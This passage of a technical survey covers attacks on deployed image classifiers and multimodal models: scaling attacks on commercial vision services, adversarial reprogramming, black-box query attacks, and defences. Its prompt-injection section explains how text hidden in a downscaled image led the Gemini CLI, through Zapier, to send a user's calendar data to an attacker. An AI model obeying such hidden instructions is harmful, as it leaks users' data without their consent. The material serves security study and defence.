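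They then attacked four commercial services, Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud) and Tencent, which disclosed neither the input size nor the scaling method. They assumed that each model took a square image between 201 and 300 pixels wide and that the service used nearest-neighbour, bilinear or bicubic scaling from either OpenCV or Pillow. This left 600 combinations to test.

The scaling attack itself provides the test. A picture made for one combination reveals its hidden content only if the service uses that combination, or one close enough to it. Xiao and colleagues divided a white image into four regions and hid a different animal in each: a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat. Each animal was made for a different combination. If the service answered "zebra", it probably used the settings for the zebra's region. Since one query tested four combinations, the full search took

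$$\frac{100 \times 2 \times 3}{4} = 150$$

queries and at most several minutes.

To measure the attack's success with the inferred settings, they collected 935 photographs from 17 categories that did not include sheep or similar animals, cropped them to 800 by 600 pixels, and hid the same sheep image in each.

| Service | Inferred input size | Inferred method | Result for the 935 attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
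| Azure | 227 × 227 | OpenCV bilinear | More than 60% had the tag "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9 |
| Baidu | 256 × 256 | OpenCV bicubic | "Sheep" or "goat" ranked first for all |
| Aliyun | 224 × 224 | OpenCV bilinear | "Sheep" or "goat" ranked first for all |
| Tencent | 224 × 224 | OpenCV bilinear | "Sheep" or "goat" ranked first for all |

Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and told the researchers that they were working on a fix. Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with them.

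These results are strong evidence that hiding a fixed input size gives little protection. The probing needs only the predicted label, so withholding scores wouldn't prevent it. An unusual size would make the search longer, but not by much. Testing every width from 32 to 600 pixels with the same six methods would take 854 queries, compared with 18 for testing only the twelve common input sizes listed in the first section.

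The experiment is weaker evidence that people would overlook the hidden sheep, because the success rates measure only what the services returned. Shrinking an image from 800 by 600 pixels to 224 by 224 gives scaling ratios of about 3.6 and 2.7. By Quiring and colleagues' formula, up to 42% of the pixels then affect the result with a bilinear filter, and all of them do with Baidu's bicubic filter. Participants in Quiring and colleagues' study missed most hidden pictures only at ratios above 5, so many of the 935 images may have had visible traces. An attacker could avoid this by starting from larger photographs, if the service accepts them.

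An attacker may not need to choose a single input size. In the OmClic paper, Wang and colleagues hid three different pictures in one image, each of which appears when the image is scaled to a different size. The same method should let an attacker hide the same picture of a wolf three times, once for each of the three most likely input sizes. The changes were almost unnoticeable in a source image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels but left some artefacts in one of 448 by 448.

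A setting that changes with every request would be harder to discover than a fixed one. Xiao and colleagues suggest deleting random rows and columns before scaling, so that the attacker can't predict which pixels the scaler will use. They don't report testing this, and they caution that the deletions must not spoil the image.

### Hidden instructions for multimodal language models

Many multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can take images of different sizes, but the products built around them often still shrink large uploads. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed how to exploit this in a blog post, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. Its researchers hid written instructions in an image instead of a second photograph. The instructions became legible when the product shrank the image, and the model followed them. This is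 prompt injection, which means putting instructions into material that a model processes for somebody else.

Prompt injection also has a different victim, a user who gets the image from the attacker and uploads it without knowing what it contains. In the attacks on classifiers, the attacker uploads the image.

The main demonstration used the Gemini CLI, Google's command-line program for its Gemini models. The researchers connected it to Zapier, a service that links different applications. When a user uploaded an apparently harmless picture, the hidden text made the model send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The attack depended on a setting, `trust=True`, which let the model use Zapier's tools without the user's confirmation. According to Trail of Bits, this setting was part of the default configuration for the Zapier connection.

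The researchers also demonstrated the scaling attack on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface, Gemini's API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI agent product. The post gives no success rates, so it shows that these products were vulnerable but not how often an attack would work.

As with the classifiers, the researchers had to find out how each product shrank images. They sent test images with patterns such as checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges. Each scaling method distorts these differently, for example by blurring an edge or adding a false pattern, and the distortions were usually enough to identify the method and the library.

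Trail of Bits also released Anamorpher, a tool that makes such images for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. For bicubic scaling, it starts with a picture with large dark areas and brightens the pixels that count most in the scaling calculation. When the image is shrunk, the dark background turns red while the letters stay black. At full size, the contrast is too low to read the letters.

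Neither the post nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a reply from Google or Genspark or mentions a fix. The abstract of a later Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), lists the same Google products and Genspark. It extends the idea to audio processing and to dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

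Later research has tried to automate the attack. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) repeatedly changed an image based on Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and report success rates of 87% and 91% for two search methods. The evidence is weak because they used only 20 images and one model, and their abstract gives a different success rate, 84.5%. The first method also reportedly needed an average of 23.4 rounds per successful attack but only 12.47 model calls per trial, although every round includes a call.

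In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to hide text in textures such as foliage or woven fabric. They showed 300 of these images to four commercial models, first at 512 by 512 pixels and then after shrinking them. They counted an attack as successful if the model reported the hidden text only in the smaller version.

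| Size after shrinking | Average success over four models |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

Few services would shrink a picture to 64 by 64 pixels before giving it to a model, so the last two rows are more relevant to real products. Reading the text also rarely led to harmful actions. When Zhao and colleagues put the images on web pages that AI agents had to use, an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash detected hidden instructions in 67.67% of runs but took a relevant malicious action in only 4%, compared with 2.33% when the pages had the comparison images. For GPT-4o, the rate of malicious actions rose from 1.67% to 3.67%.

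These figures don't contradict Trail of Bits' findings, because Trail of Bits tailored each image to a particular product's scaling method, while Zhao and colleagues made general-purpose images and did the shrinking themselves. They didn't retest Trail of Bits' images on the same products, so their results don't show whether Google and Genspark have since removed the weakness.

### Scaling methods that resist the attack

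For classifiers, the best-supported defence is to replace the scaling method. Area scaling would defeat the attack on the sheep picture because it averages all 16 pixels in the 4 by 4 block, so changing one pixel to 40 would give the model a value of 190. To bring the average down to 40, the attacker could turn 12 of the pixels black and set a thirteenth to 40, but little of the sheep would remain.

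Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks specifically against area scaling. One spread small changes over the whole block, and the other changed as few pixels as possible, which was still typically about half of all pixels. Both gave the model the target picture every time, but parts of it were visible in every attack image. Choosing the most suitable source photograph for each target reduced the damage, and it raised the first method's average image quality slightly above the cutoff below which they automatically counted an attack as failed. Their conclusion that area scaling held up in this case is therefore based on looking at the images, where the target was still visible.

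Pillow's wider filters also resisted the attack. When Quiring and colleagues limited how many pixels their attack could change freely, it never succeeded against bilinear scaling. It succeeded once in 120 attempts against bicubic scaling, but left obvious traces.

Robust scaling stops the attacker from choosing the label, but the leftover dots can still make the model misclassify the picture. To recover the right answer, Quiring and colleagues propose a filter that runs before scaling. It replaces each pixel that the scaling method will read with the median of the neighbouring pixels that the method won't read. In the sheep example, the neighbours of the altered pixel all have a brightness of 200, so the filter changes the 40 back to 200.

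The median filter stopped every standard attack in the tests and restored the original prediction for at least 99.6% of the attack images. On unaltered images, the prediction stayed correct in at least 98.9% of cases. An attacker who knew about the filter had to change about 40% of the pixels around each critical pixel before it began to fail, and changing 20% already left clear traces. A faster version, which copies a random neighbouring pixel instead of computing the median, preserved the prediction for only 89% to 98% of unaltered images. The median filter still took much less time than running VGG19, so most services would have little reason to prefer the random version.

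Trail of Bits considers it unsafe to rely on finding the least vulnerable scaling method. This seems too pessimistic for classifiers, because attacks on area scaling performed poorly. The advice has more support for multimodal models. Quiring and colleagues tested whole photographs as targets, and a few words in a dark corner may be easier to hide. Zhao and colleagues also found that area scaling barely reduced the success rate of their attack, from 68% to 67%, probably because the letters in their images consist of broad light and dark areas, which averaging preserves.

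### Detection, upload limits and previews

A detector can compare an image with its shrunken version. Xiao and colleagues compared how often each brightness value occurred in the two. In their example, the similarity was 0.96 for an ordinary picture and 0.50 for a picture of a sheep that shrank to a wolf. They write that the method worked well in most cases but don't give an error rate. It should work less well if the attacker picks two pictures with similar colours or hides only a small detail. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) also considers attackers who blend the target into the shrunken source instead of completely replacing the source, and notes that small changes are difficult to detect.

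Zhao and colleagues built ScaleGuard, a detector for hidden text. It has a model read each image at 512 by 512 pixels and in nine smaller versions, and rejects the image if the smaller versions consistently contain text that the large one doesn't. On 70 attack images, ScaleGuard reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the researchers retrained their image generator to evade the detector, it still reduced the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on 40 new images. It rejected none of the 110 clean images in the two tests, but a sample of this size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 2% or 3%. ScaleGuard also has to examine ten versions of every upload.

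Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking them. This removes the weakness if the limit equals the model's input size. A looser limit only reduces how much the service shrinks images. If a classifier takes 224 by 224 pixels and the service accepts up to 448 by 448, a bilinear filter of width 2 can use every pixel, but nearest-neighbour scaling still ignores three quarters of them. A strict limit is practical for a factory camera with a fixed format, but a public service would have to ask users to resize their photographs.

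If a product must shrink images, Trail of Bits advises showing users the version that the model receives, even in command-line programs. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original high-resolution image, so its users could not see the hidden text. A preview helps someone who unknowingly uploads an attacker's picture. It doesn't help when the attacker uploads the picture, for example to get a forbidden image past an automatic content filter, or when no person looks at the images.

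Trail of Bits' strongest recommendation is that text in an image should never be able to start a sensitive action, such as sending calendar data to an email address, without the user's explicit confirmation. Hidden text can still reach the model, but requiring confirmation limits the damage from any injected instruction, including one visible at full size, which no check of the scaling step would catch.

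## Adversarial reprogramming: making a classifier do another task through its interface

Adversarial reprogramming makes a deployed classifier do a task it wasn't trained for. For example, an attacker can use a model that labels photographs to read handwritten digits. The attacker writes a wrapper, a program on their own computer that turns each input of the new task into a valid input for the target model and translates the model's label into an answer to the new task. The attacker doesn't change the target model, so other users get the same answers as before.

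Query access is enough to run a finished wrapper, but designing one may take the model's weights or a very large number of queries.

### Two mappings around an unchanged model

*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) gives a compact formula. If the target model computes $F$ and the attacker wants to compute $G$, the attacker looks for two mappings such that

$$G \approx h_{\text{out}} \circ F \circ h_{\text{in}}$$

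The input mapping $h_{\text{in}}$ runs before the model, and the output mapping $h_{\text{out}}$ runs after it. Suppose someone wants to use the toy model from the first section, whose labels are "cat", "fox" and "dog", to tell drawings of circles from drawings of squares. The output mapping could convert "cat" to "circle" and "dog" to "square". The input mapping then has to change every drawing in the same way, so that the model labels the circles "cat" and the squares "dog".

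The attacker needs the published interface to set up adversarial reprogramming, because the input mapping must produce arrays of the right shape and value range, and the output mapping must use the model's labels.

### Reading digits with a photograph classifier

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein introduced adversarial reprogramming in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018). One of their targets was Inception V3, which classifies 299 by 299 pixel images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The new task was to classify 28 by 28 pixel MNIST digits.

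The wrapper places the digit in the centre of a full-size picture and fills the rest with a coloured pattern, the adversarial program, which is the same for every digit. The digit takes up 784 of the 89,401 pixels, less than 1%. Ten ImageNet labels stand for the ten digits, so "tench" might mean 0 and "goldfish" 1. The researchers took the first ten labels on the list, which have nothing to do with digits.

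They computed the frame as

$$P = \tanh(W \odot M)$$

where $W$ contains the numbers to be learned and the mask $M$ is 0 where the digit goes and 1 elsewhere. The function $\tanh$ keeps every value between −1 and 1, the range that the model takes. If $X$ is the picture with the digit in the centre and $y$ is the correct digit, training minimises

$$-\log p\big(h(y)\mid X+P\big) + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

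over many digits. The first term is large when the model gives a low score to $h(y)$, the label that stands for the digit. The second discourages extreme values in $W$. This training uses the model's gradients, so the attacker needs its weights. Afterwards the wrapper only has to add the frame to each new digit and look up the label.

Elsayed and colleagues repeated the experiment with six ImageNet classifiers and several new tasks. Each task had ten possible answers, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

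| New task | Accuracy, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|
| Counting 1 to 10 squares | 97.6% to 99.99% |
| Reading digits | 95.0% to 97.5% |
| Reading digits with shuffled pixels | 96.8% to 97.2% |
| Classifying CIFAR10 photographs | 58.6% to 69.1% |

In the third task, the researchers rearranged the pixels of every digit in the same way, so that it no longer looked like a digit or anything else. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on the new task's images resembling those of the original task. Training the target on ImageNet mattered, however, because when the researchers gave the models random weights, five of the six read at most 45.4% of the digits correctly, though one ResNet still reached 93.3%.

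A frame could not reprogram a linear model, because it would add the same constant to a given class's score regardless of the digit. In a neural network, the frame can also change how later layers process the digit, but the same frame must work for every input. *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021) examined this condition. According to the summary by Zheng, Feng and colleagues in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), reprogramming works better when the changes that help one input also help the others, and when the model takes larger inputs.

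Adversarial training gave almost no protection. Inception V3 classified 97.53% of the digits correctly without it and 97.52% with it. Such training prepares a model for tiny changes to familiar images, but an attacker can make the frame as conspicuous as they like.

Adversarial reprogramming is a poor way to read digits. The small MNIST network in the ATNet experiments was 99.49% accurate, and the plain ResNet18 classified 95% of CIFAR10 pictures correctly.

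### Commercial services and query costs

Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, estimated the gradients from the model's outputs, so their method doesn't need the weights. For each training picture, their program sends the framed picture once, then $q$ more times with small random changes to the frame. One pass through $n$ pictures therefore takes $n(q+1)$ queries.

They tried this on two ready-made services from Clarifai, an image-recognition company, and on a model trained with Microsoft's Custom Vision. The Clarifai services detect unsafe images. For Custom Vision, the researchers uploaded traffic signs and Microsoft's software trained a model that they couldn't inspect. The new tasks were to recognise autism from maps of brain activity and to grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. These are the results with the most queries for each combination:

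| Service and number of labels | New task | Queries | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai NSFW, 2 | Autism, 2 classes | 24,000 | 65.70% | $23.20 |
| Clarifai Moderation, 5 | Autism, 2 classes | 23,800 | 67.32% | $23.04 |
| Clarifai Moderation, 5 | Eye disease, 5 grades | 26,400 | 72.75% | $31.68 |
| Custom Vision, 43 | Autism, 2 classes | 10,230 | 67.80% | $20.46 |

The 10,230 queries to Custom Vision make up one pass through the 930 training records with $q = 10$, at 11 queries per record. The paper's text gives an accuracy of 69.15%, slightly higher than the figure in its table. With $q = 1$, the cost fell to $3.72, but accuracy was only 48.15%, no better than guessing.

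The results show that reprogramming works on real services, but not that it works well enough to be useful. The autism test had only 104 records, so the margin of error is about plus or minus nine percentage points. Two earlier models designed for this task scored 65.4% and 69.4% in the researchers' comparison, about the same as the reprogrammed services. For eye disease, a ResNet 50 trained from scratch scored 73.44%, though with twice as many training pictures. Classifying each new picture also requires another paid query.

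An attacker can use fewer queries by first computing a frame on a model whose weights are public. Zheng and colleagues reprogrammed AlexNet to classify skin lesions and reached 79.72% with 51,480 queries. When they started from a frame made for a ResNet, they reached 78.71% with 4,680 queries.

### Reprogramming a service or training a model locally

A more recent comparison gives even less reason to reprogram a service. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, classified satellite images by land type using 160 labelled training images. On Clarifai, the method of Tsai and colleagues reached 68.1% accuracy for $48.10, and a later query-based method called BlackVIP reached 72.1% for $67.30. Both totals include the cost of classifying the test images.

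The paper's own method sends each training picture to the service once, trains a freely available model to imitate the answers, and then computes a frame for that local model. It reached 83.2% for $0.20 and doesn't need the service after the training pictures have been sent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts both images and text. Asking it directly to classify the pictures gave 59.4% accuracy and cost $14.60. Reprogramming it by queries gave 59.1% with one method, for $72.20, and 60.1% with the other, for $101. They think GPT-4o reacts too little to small input changes for query-based reprogramming to find a useful frame.

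Another test used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, as the service. The two query-based methods reached 77.3% and 73.3%. Adapting a public image model with a frame and a new final layer reached 80.1% without querying any service. Someone who has the labelled pictures needed to design a wrapper can therefore often do better with a local model.

### Backdoor-as-a-Service and its search for masks

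Cerreta and Costa present a new version of the idea called Backdoor-as-a-Service, with a tool named BADAAS. Their attacker can only query the target, and cannot influence its training or watch other people's queries.

One proposed condition for reprogramming is that the new task has no more possible inputs and no more classes than the old one. A model that distinguishes ten digits might be able to separate two letters, but probably not all 26. The limit on classes makes sense for a wrapper that sends one query and gets one label, but a wrapper could get more combinations of answers by sending several queries with different transformations. Three queries to a model with two labels, for example, have eight possible outcomes. Meeting both limits doesn't guarantee success, since the model may not respond to the difference the attacker wants to detect.

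BADAAS doesn't learn a frame. It looks for a mask that divides the picture into rectangles and changes each one, for instance by making it brighter. A tree describes the mask: every branch splits an area in two, and every leaf holds the change for one rectangle. The tool finds a good tree with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution:

1. It creates 32 random trees.
2. It applies each mask to 400 training pictures from each of the two new classes, sends the results to the target model and calculates how well the mask separates the classes.
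3. It keeps the four best trees and fills the other places by combining parts of successful trees and changing some leaves at random.
4. It repeats the evaluation and selection for hundreds of generations, replacing a fifth of the training pictures every 50 generations.

For two classes $A$ and $B$, the fitness of a tree $t$ is

$$\text{fitness}(t) = \big\|(\mu_A, \mu_B)\big\| - \beta Z(t)$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the average score that the masked pictures of class $A$ get for the label the attacker has assigned to $A$, and $\mu_B$ is the corresponding average for $B$. The penalty $Z(t)$ favours small trees.

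The paper doesn't specify which norm the bars stand for, and the choice matters. With the usual Euclidean norm, a useless mask that makes the model give every picture the label for $A$ with full confidence scores $\|(1,0)\| = 1$, while a mask with an average of 0.70 for both classes scores only 0.99. Adding the two averages instead would give 1 and 1.4, which ranks the better mask higher.

### Letters from a digit classifier

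The first experiment targeted a small network that classified more than 99% of MNIST digits correctly. Cerreta and Costa used it to distinguish handwritten A's from B's, reading the label 4 as A and 8 as B. On 1,000 examples of each letter, the wrapper correctly identified 97.9% of the A's and 95.0% of the B's, an average of 96.45%.

The digit classifier's accuracy without the mask would be a more informative baseline than the 50% expected from guessing. A handwritten A can look like a 4, and a B like an 8, so the classifier may separate many of the letters without any mask. The paper doesn't report this accuracy, so the mask's contribution is unknown.

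It also doesn't compare the wrapper with a small network trained directly on the letters. The attacker already has the labelled letters needed to train one. Since the target can learn ten digits with over 99% accuracy, a similar network should learn two letters easily.

### Demographic groups from a filter for unsafe images

The second target was an image filter from the company FalconsAI, which labels pictures "normal" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Cerreta and Costa tried to use it to sort face photographs from a public collection by ethnicity (black or white), age (25 and under, or over 25) and gender. They ran the search three times for each task and combined the three masks in a weighted vote.

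| New task | Accuracy in three runs | Accuracy of the combined masks |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 73%, 84%, 86% | 87% |
| Age | 65%, 64%, 64% | 68% |
| Gender | 66%, 66%, 64% | 69% |

According to the text, each task had 7,000 training and 1,000 validation pictures, but the published counts of right and wrong answers add up to only 500 per run. With 500 pictures, a result of 65% has a margin of error of about four points. All the results are therefore better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the age and gender predictions would be wrong for about one person in three.

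This experiment also lacks the two important baselines, the filter's answers to unmasked faces and a small model trained on the same photographs. For ethnicity, a comparison with a simple brightness threshold would also help. The masks change brightness and colour, so they may mainly turn the filter into a crude test of how light the face is, in which case the threshold might do almost as well.

Cerreta and Costa suggest that their method could also reveal bias. In 12 runs of the ethnicity task, every mask assigned white faces to "nsfw", and they argue that an unbiased filter should have produced both assignments equally often. They say that this doesn't prove a bias. It may not even be evidence of one, because the fitness function, as printed, rewards "normal" for one group and "nsfw" for the other, so the search would favour the same assignment in every run.

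### Whether the attack is a backdoor and needs only queries

This attack is not a backdoor in the usual sense, because nobody has planted anything in the model. A BADAAS mask also differs from a trigger such as TrojanNet's, which makes the model assign every picture to the attacker's chosen class. With the mask, the model's answer must still depend on the picture, because the wrapper would be useless if the model answered 4 for every letter.

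Cerreta and Costa argue that their attack activates a "latent" task the model has already learned. The filter's scores may well contain information about the people in the pictures, but that is an unintended correlation. The attack is a form of adversarial reprogramming because it places two mappings around an unchanged model. Cerreta and Costa distinguish it from earlier work partly because it needs only queries, but Tsai and colleagues, whom they don't cite, had already reprogrammed commercial services using only queries in 2020.

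The paper's experiments don't fully meet the query-only condition. BADAAS uses saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the model's output, to decide which leaves to change most often. The method it cites, by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, computes these maps from gradients, which requires the model's weights. An attacker could estimate a map with queries, take one from another model, or change leaves without one. The search would probably still work, perhaps more slowly, but the paper doesn't report a run without the maps.

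The fitness function uses the digit classifier's scores, although the classifier supposedly returned only labels. This problem is easier to fix, because the attacker could replace the average score with the share of pictures that get the right label. If the classifier labeled 260 of 400 A's as 4, $\mu_A$ would be 0.65.

Nor was the image filter a remote service in the experiment. The researchers ran it through a Hugging Face software library, on a computer with its own graphics card. One mask took about five hours and up to

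$$32 \times 2 \times 400 \times 1000 = 25.6 \text{ million}$$

queries. At the price in the 2026 Clarifai test, about $1.20 per thousand, that would cost roughly $31,000. An attacker might avoid the expense by downloading the same model, finding the mask offline and using it on the online version, but somebody with a copy of the model doesn't need a query-only attack.

### How well the evidence supports the claims about defences

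Cerreta and Costa's tests don't support their broad conclusion that attackers using their strategy currently cannot be effectively countered. Using finished masks, they shifted, blurred, compressed or brightened the masked pictures before passing them to the filter. Accuracy fell by at most 2.1 percentage points, so mild processing of this kind is a weak defence. But each change was fixed, whereas the defence they discuss would vary at random. They also didn't apply the changes during the search for masks, when the changes might have disrupted the genetic algorithm.

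They didn't test query monitoring, but acknowledge that it might raise the attacker's costs substantially. Earlier work by Zheng and colleagues supports this. Their detector compared each query with the same user's previous ones while an attacker used queries to compute a frame. It raised 83% to 97% of the possible alarms, or 68% to 89% when the attacker started from another model's frame. Zheng and colleagues didn't test BADAAS or an attacker who tries to avoid detection, but BADAAS should be conspicuous because it sends the same faces under 32 masks in every generation.

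Limiting queries would also help against BADAAS. With a limit of 10,000 queries per account per day, finding one mask could take 2,560 account-days. The same limit would barely delay the attack on Custom Vision, which took 10,230 queries.

### What harm a wrapper can do

Elsayed and colleagues warn that attackers could steal computing resources. In their example, someone reprograms a photo service's classifier to solve CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, in order to create spam accounts. The attack makes sense only if the service is free or somebody else pays for it, because a customer who pays for each query isn't stealing anything, and a local model is usually cheaper.

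Unintended inferences about people are a more serious concern. Someone could sort photographs by ethnicity with a service whose operator never offered that function and may prohibit it. The sorting harms the people in the photographs whether the attacker uses a wrapper or a purpose-built model, and wrong answers can harm them too. But the wrapper adds little to what the attacker could already do, since designing it requires thousands of faces labelled by group.

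A wrapper lets the attacker shift responsibility to the operator. Because the operator's computers process the faces, an investigator might conclude that the operator's model is sorting people. The operator's records would contain only altered photographs labeled "normal" and "nsfw", because the attacker's computer translates those labels into "black" and "white". An operator who keeps no record of the inputs would find it hard to show what had happened.

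### Output restrictions and input checks

The published method of Tsai and colleagues estimates gradients from scores and often averages the scores of several labels for each new answer, so returning only labels would stop it. Returning only the top k scores could also omit some that it needs. Neither restriction would much hinder a genetic search that counts labels. A filter for unsafe images has to return at least "yes" or "no", which is enough to reprogram it for a task with two classes.

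Checking the inputs is more promising when those for the new task look nothing like those for the old one. An operator could easily distinguish a brain map inside a coloured frame from a holiday photograph, and reject the map. But the attacker can make the frame fainter, or hide both the frame and the new input in an ordinary picture. Elsayed and colleagues did both with digits, and the classifier still classified many of them correctly, though its accuracy fell.

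Faces are harder to screen out, because a filter for unsafe images has to accept photographs of people. The operator could look for the same pattern of rectangles across many faces from one account. An attacker could respond by rotating between several patterns, but would first have to find each one.

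## Query attacks: finding misclassified inputs from scores or labels

In a query attack, the attacker finds an adversarial example using only the target model's outputs. The attacker starts with a picture that the model classifies correctly, sends the model altered copies, and uses each output to decide what to change next.

A reprogramming attacker can use thousands of queries to make one frame and then apply it to every input. A query attacker usually has to start again for each picture, so the attack is practical only if each picture takes few enough queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how the number of queries per picture depends on what the model returns.

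### Three settings and their costs

The researchers attacked Inception V3, the 1,000-class model from the digit-reading experiment. For each test photograph, they picked a wrong class at random and tried to make the model output it. They changed each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

| Setting | What the attacker sees | Success | Median queries | Cost at $2.40 per 1,000 |
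|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Partial information | Top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Label-only | Top class | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Ilyas and colleagues quote the price for Clarifai's filter for unsafe images. The first two rows come from 1,000 photographs each and the last from 100, probably because that attack took so many queries. Their definitions of the second and third settings also cover services that return several classes, but they tested the hardest case, where the service returns only one.

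### How scores replace gradients

An attacker who doesn't have the model's weights can still measure its gradient. The simplest way is to raise one pixel value slightly, lower it by the same amount, and compare the two scores of the wanted class, then do the same for every other value. This is the method of finite differences. It takes two queries per number, so one gradient for an input of 224 by 224 by 3 takes

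$$2 \times 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 301{,}056$$

queries. For Inception V3's larger input it takes 536,406, and an attack needs a new gradient after every step. Ten steps would take 5.4 million queries.

Ilyas and colleagues instead change all the values at once, in random directions. If $P(y\mid x)$ is the score of the wanted class $y$ for picture $x$, their estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(y\mid x+\sigma u_i)-P(y\mid x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

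where each $u_i$ is a list of random numbers as long as the input, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the change. A direction that raises the score counts positively in the sum, and one that lowers it counts negatively.

Suppose that the toy model's photograph of a cat consists of only three numbers, and that the attacker wants the answer "dog", which has a score of 0.042. The true gradient is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1), but the attacker doesn't know this. With $\sigma = 0.001$ and two directions, made up of 1 and −1 to keep the arithmetic simple, the queries give:

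| Direction | Score after adding it | Score after subtracting it | Difference divided by 2σ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1) | 0.0426 | 0.0414 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.6, 0.6) |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.0422 | 0.0418 | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |

The average is (0.4, −0.2, 0.4). Its signs are right despite the wrong sizes, and the attack uses only the signs. It raises the first and third numbers by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01, which increases the score for "dog" to about 0.048. The program then trims any change that exceeds the bound and estimates a new gradient. This step took four queries, compared with six for finite differences.

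The saving is much larger for real pictures. The researchers used 50 queries per estimate, so the median attack of 11,550 queries took 231 steps. They estimated a 100- to 1,000-fold improvement over earlier ways of approximating the gradient, but didn't compare the methods directly because the earlier work measured perturbations differently.

These estimates are very rough. Fifty queries test 25 directions, while Inception V3's input has 268,203 numbers, so on average the estimate captures less than 0.01% of the gradient's squared length. For a CIFAR10 picture with 3,072 numbers, the same 50 queries would capture 0.8%. Reaching the same accuracy on a larger input therefore takes proportionally more queries. The attack still works because it takes many steps, and a rough estimate is enough for each step to raise the score a little.

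### What each answer tells the attacker

In the toy example, a label-only service would have answered "cat" all four times, and the attacker would have learned nothing.

A service that returns only the top classes creates a similar problem, because the wanted class may be missing from the answer. Ilyas and colleagues solve it by starting from a picture of the wanted class, such as a real dog. Their program then alternates between moving the picture closer to the original, as long as "dog" remains in the answer, and adjusting the picture to raise the score for "dog".

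In the label-only setting, the attack builds a substitute for the score by making 50 copies of the current picture, each with random noise added, and counting how many the model still labels "dog". A picture that keeps its label in 45 of the 50 tests is presumably further inside the "dog" region than one that keeps it in 30. Each substitute score takes 50 queries instead of one, which accounts for most of the extra queries. Fifty times the partial-information median is about 2.5 million, close to the 2.7 million measured for the label-only attack.

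They also tried the partial-information attack on Google Cloud Vision, which had no public list of labels and returned a varying number of them. They started with a photograph of a dog and altered it until it looked like a photograph of skiers. The service's top labels were still "Dog" at 91% and "Dog Like Mammal" at 87%, followed by "Snow", which fits the skiing scene, at 84%. The paper describes only this one picture, with a perturbation bound of 0.1, twice that of the main experiment, and gives no query count or success rate for the service.

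### Walking along the decision boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published a different label-only method, the Boundary Attack, in the same year. It also starts from a picture that the model already assigns to the wanted class. It takes small random steps towards the original and keeps only those that don't change the label. The picture moves along the decision boundary, the border between inputs with the wanted label and all others, until it looks like the original.

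HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, makes better use of each label. It first finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a picture with the wanted label and the original. Ten queries are enough to locate the crossing to within about a thousandth of that distance. It then tests random directions around the crossing point $x_b$ and combines the answers:

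$$\hat v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_b+\delta u_i)\,u_i$$

Here $\delta$ is the test step size, and $\phi$ is 1 if the model gives the wanted label and −1 otherwise. The formula resembles the one for scores, but uses $\phi$ instead of a measured difference. It works because a tiny change at the boundary can flip the label, so nearly every query provides information. The result points towards the side with the wanted label. The attack steps in that direction, searches for the boundary again, and repeats.

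Removing scores from the output means the attack needs more queries, but it can't stop the attack, because any useful classifier has to reveal which side of the decision boundary an input is on.

### How input size affects the cost in practice

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, a paper on detecting query attacks, ran the method of Ilyas and colleagues and several others on classifiers with different input sizes. The attacker again wanted a particular wrong label. These are the median numbers of queries without any defence:

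| Attack | CIFAR10 (3,072 numbers) | Traffic signs (6,912) | ImageNet (150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, all scores | 1,961 | 24,829 | 10,213 |
| ECO, all scores | 760 | 2,994 | 3,066 |
| HopSkipJump, labels | 957 | 3,968 | 12,625 |
| Boundary Attack, labels | 2,076 | Over 100,000 | 69,509 |

The label-only attacks used a different measure of perturbation, so it is safer to compare numbers within a row than between rows. An ImageNet input is 49 times as large as a CIFAR10 input, but the attacks took only 4 to 33 times as many queries on ImageNet.

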